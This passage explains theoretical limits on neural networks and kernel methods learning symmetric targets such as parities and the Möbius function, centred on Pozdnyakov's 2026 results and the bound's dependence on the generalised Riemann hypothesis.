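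Parities are one example, where each input is a string of d numbers, each 1 or −1, and the target is the product of the numbers at k fixed positions. Different choices of the k positions give uncorrelated functions, so under permutations α is 1 divided by the number of ways to choose k positions from d. With ηR = s, the bound allows an even chance of success only after about 1/α steps. When d is 50, that is about 1,225 steps for k = 2 and about ten billion for k = 10.

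A target can be much easier to learn when its terms introduce positions gradually. Abbe and Boix-Adserà compare sums of products by how many new positions each term adds. In x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, every term adds one, so a network can find the positions one at a time. The product x₁x₂x₃ alone adds all three at once, and they prove that learning it requires on the order of d³ steps if the step size, clipping length and noise stay fixed as d grows.

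The product of all d entries can be hard to learn for reasons other than symmetry. Permutations leave this function unchanged, and sign flips can only reverse its sign, so α = 1 and the bound is useless. Abbe and Boix-Adserà describe starting weights from which a network learns it efficiently. Yet networks with normally distributed starting weights failed to learn it in earlier experiments, and nobody had proved why.

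The noise is a weakness of the theory, because engineers do not normally add it. Abbe and Boix-Adserà have a result for ordinary stochastic gradient descent, which uses one random example at a time, but it relies on an assumption from cryptography. If a fully connected network with a symmetric initialization could learn the sum of the entries modulo 8 from noisy labels in a reasonable time, it could also learn every version of that sum with some signs flipped. It could then be used to solve a problem about noisy parities that cryptographers believe is hard.

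### The Möbius function

In April 2026, a number theorist's question led to a new use of these bounds. The Möbius function μ(n) is 0 if a square larger than 1 divides n. Otherwise it is 1 if n has an even number of prime factors and −1 if n has an odd number of them. So μ(10) = 1, μ(30) = −1 and μ(12) = 0. Its values look random, and Pozdnyakov (2026) proves in *On (Not) Learning the Möbius Function* that a large class of learners cannot predict them.

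The network receives the number n either as its remainders after division by d different primes or as its d digits in base p, for a fixed prime p. With the primes 2, 3, 5 and 7, the number 10 becomes the remainders 0, 1, 0 and 3. Each remainder or digit is represented as a point on its own circle, with one equally spaced position for each possible value. Adding 1 to a remainder or digit moves its point one step around the circle, which is a rotation of the input. If all X possible inputs, the numbers from 0 to X − 1, are equally likely, these rotations do not change the distribution.

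Pozdnyakov assumes a fully connected network of any width and depth, with normally distributed starting weights, trained by noisy gradient descent. The number of steps, the clipping length and the inverse of the noise level can grow no faster than some fixed power of d. Pozdnyakov proves that this network almost certainly fails to beat always answering 0 by more than some fixed power of 1/d. For remainders, the probability of success falls faster than any power of 1/d. For digits, it is below exp(−A d^(1/10)) for some positive constant A.

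When n is given as remainders, turning the circles adds a constant to n, wrapping around to 0 after X − 1. A network that could learn μ(n) would therefore also have to learn the whole enlarged class, which is μ(n + c) for every shift c. The alignment is the square of the largest correlation between μ and any regular wave. Harold Davenport proved in 1937 that such correlations shrink faster than any power of 1/log X. When n is given as digits, Pozdnyakov had to extend later work by Ben Green and Jean Bourgain on binary numbers.

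The same quantity, α, also limits kernel methods, and for them it sets a minimum number of examples. If the target is scaled to have mean square 1, a method with an invariant kernel needs at least (1 − ε)/α examples to bring its squared error below ε.

Pozdnyakov noted that the bounds would become stronger under the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which was still open in April 2026. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it for the functions in question in November 2026 with the company's AI model Claude, and computer checks by Michael Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed the result. The stronger bound for remainders depends on this hypothesis, under which Baker and Harman showed in 1991 that the sum of μ(n) times any regular wave, over all n below X, has size at most about X^(3/4). Dividing by X and squaring gives an α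 of at most about 1/√X, so an invariant kernel method needs at least roughly √X examples, a number that grows exponentially with the length of n. Davenport's theorem alone shows only that the number grows faster than any power of log X.

The failure concerns the sign of μ(n) more than its zeros. Pozdnyakov cites experiments by David Lowry-Duda in which transformers learned with some success to predict from remainders whether μ(n) is 0, but predicted μ(n) itself barely better than guessing. Small primes explain the partial success, since a number divisible by 2 is more likely than others to be divisible by 4.

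### Three ways out

According to Pozdnyakov, a successful learner would have to use another encoding, break the symmetry, or train by a method outside the three classes the paper covers. The third class consists of algorithms that get information about the target only through approximate correlations with it. A transformer with a learned vector for each digit, trained by stochastic gradient descent, does all of these things. Pozdnyakov still expects it to fail, but the theorems do not show that it will.

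In the sign task, a small change to the encoding can be enough. If each input gains a coordinate that equals the sum of the others, flipping the sign of an unseen coordinate produces an input that never occurs, so the flip no longer forces a mistake. A linear model that starts at zero can then learn the whole task from one example, because every example trains the weight of the added coordinate.

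Other learners may have too few symmetries to matter. For a target with mean square 1, α is at least 1 divided by the number of maps in the group, so the bound for kernel methods is at most the number of maps. A transformer with fixed position information is invariant under renaming the digits everywhere at once. Base 7 has 5,040 such renamings, however long the numbers are, so this symmetry alone cannot make the task harder as the numbers get longer.

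The bounds do not apply to pretrained models because their starting weights are not symmetric. For example, a linear model that starts with every weight equal to 1 solves the sign task before seeing any examples. Pretraining on related data could produce such weights, but n counts only the examples seen after pretraining.
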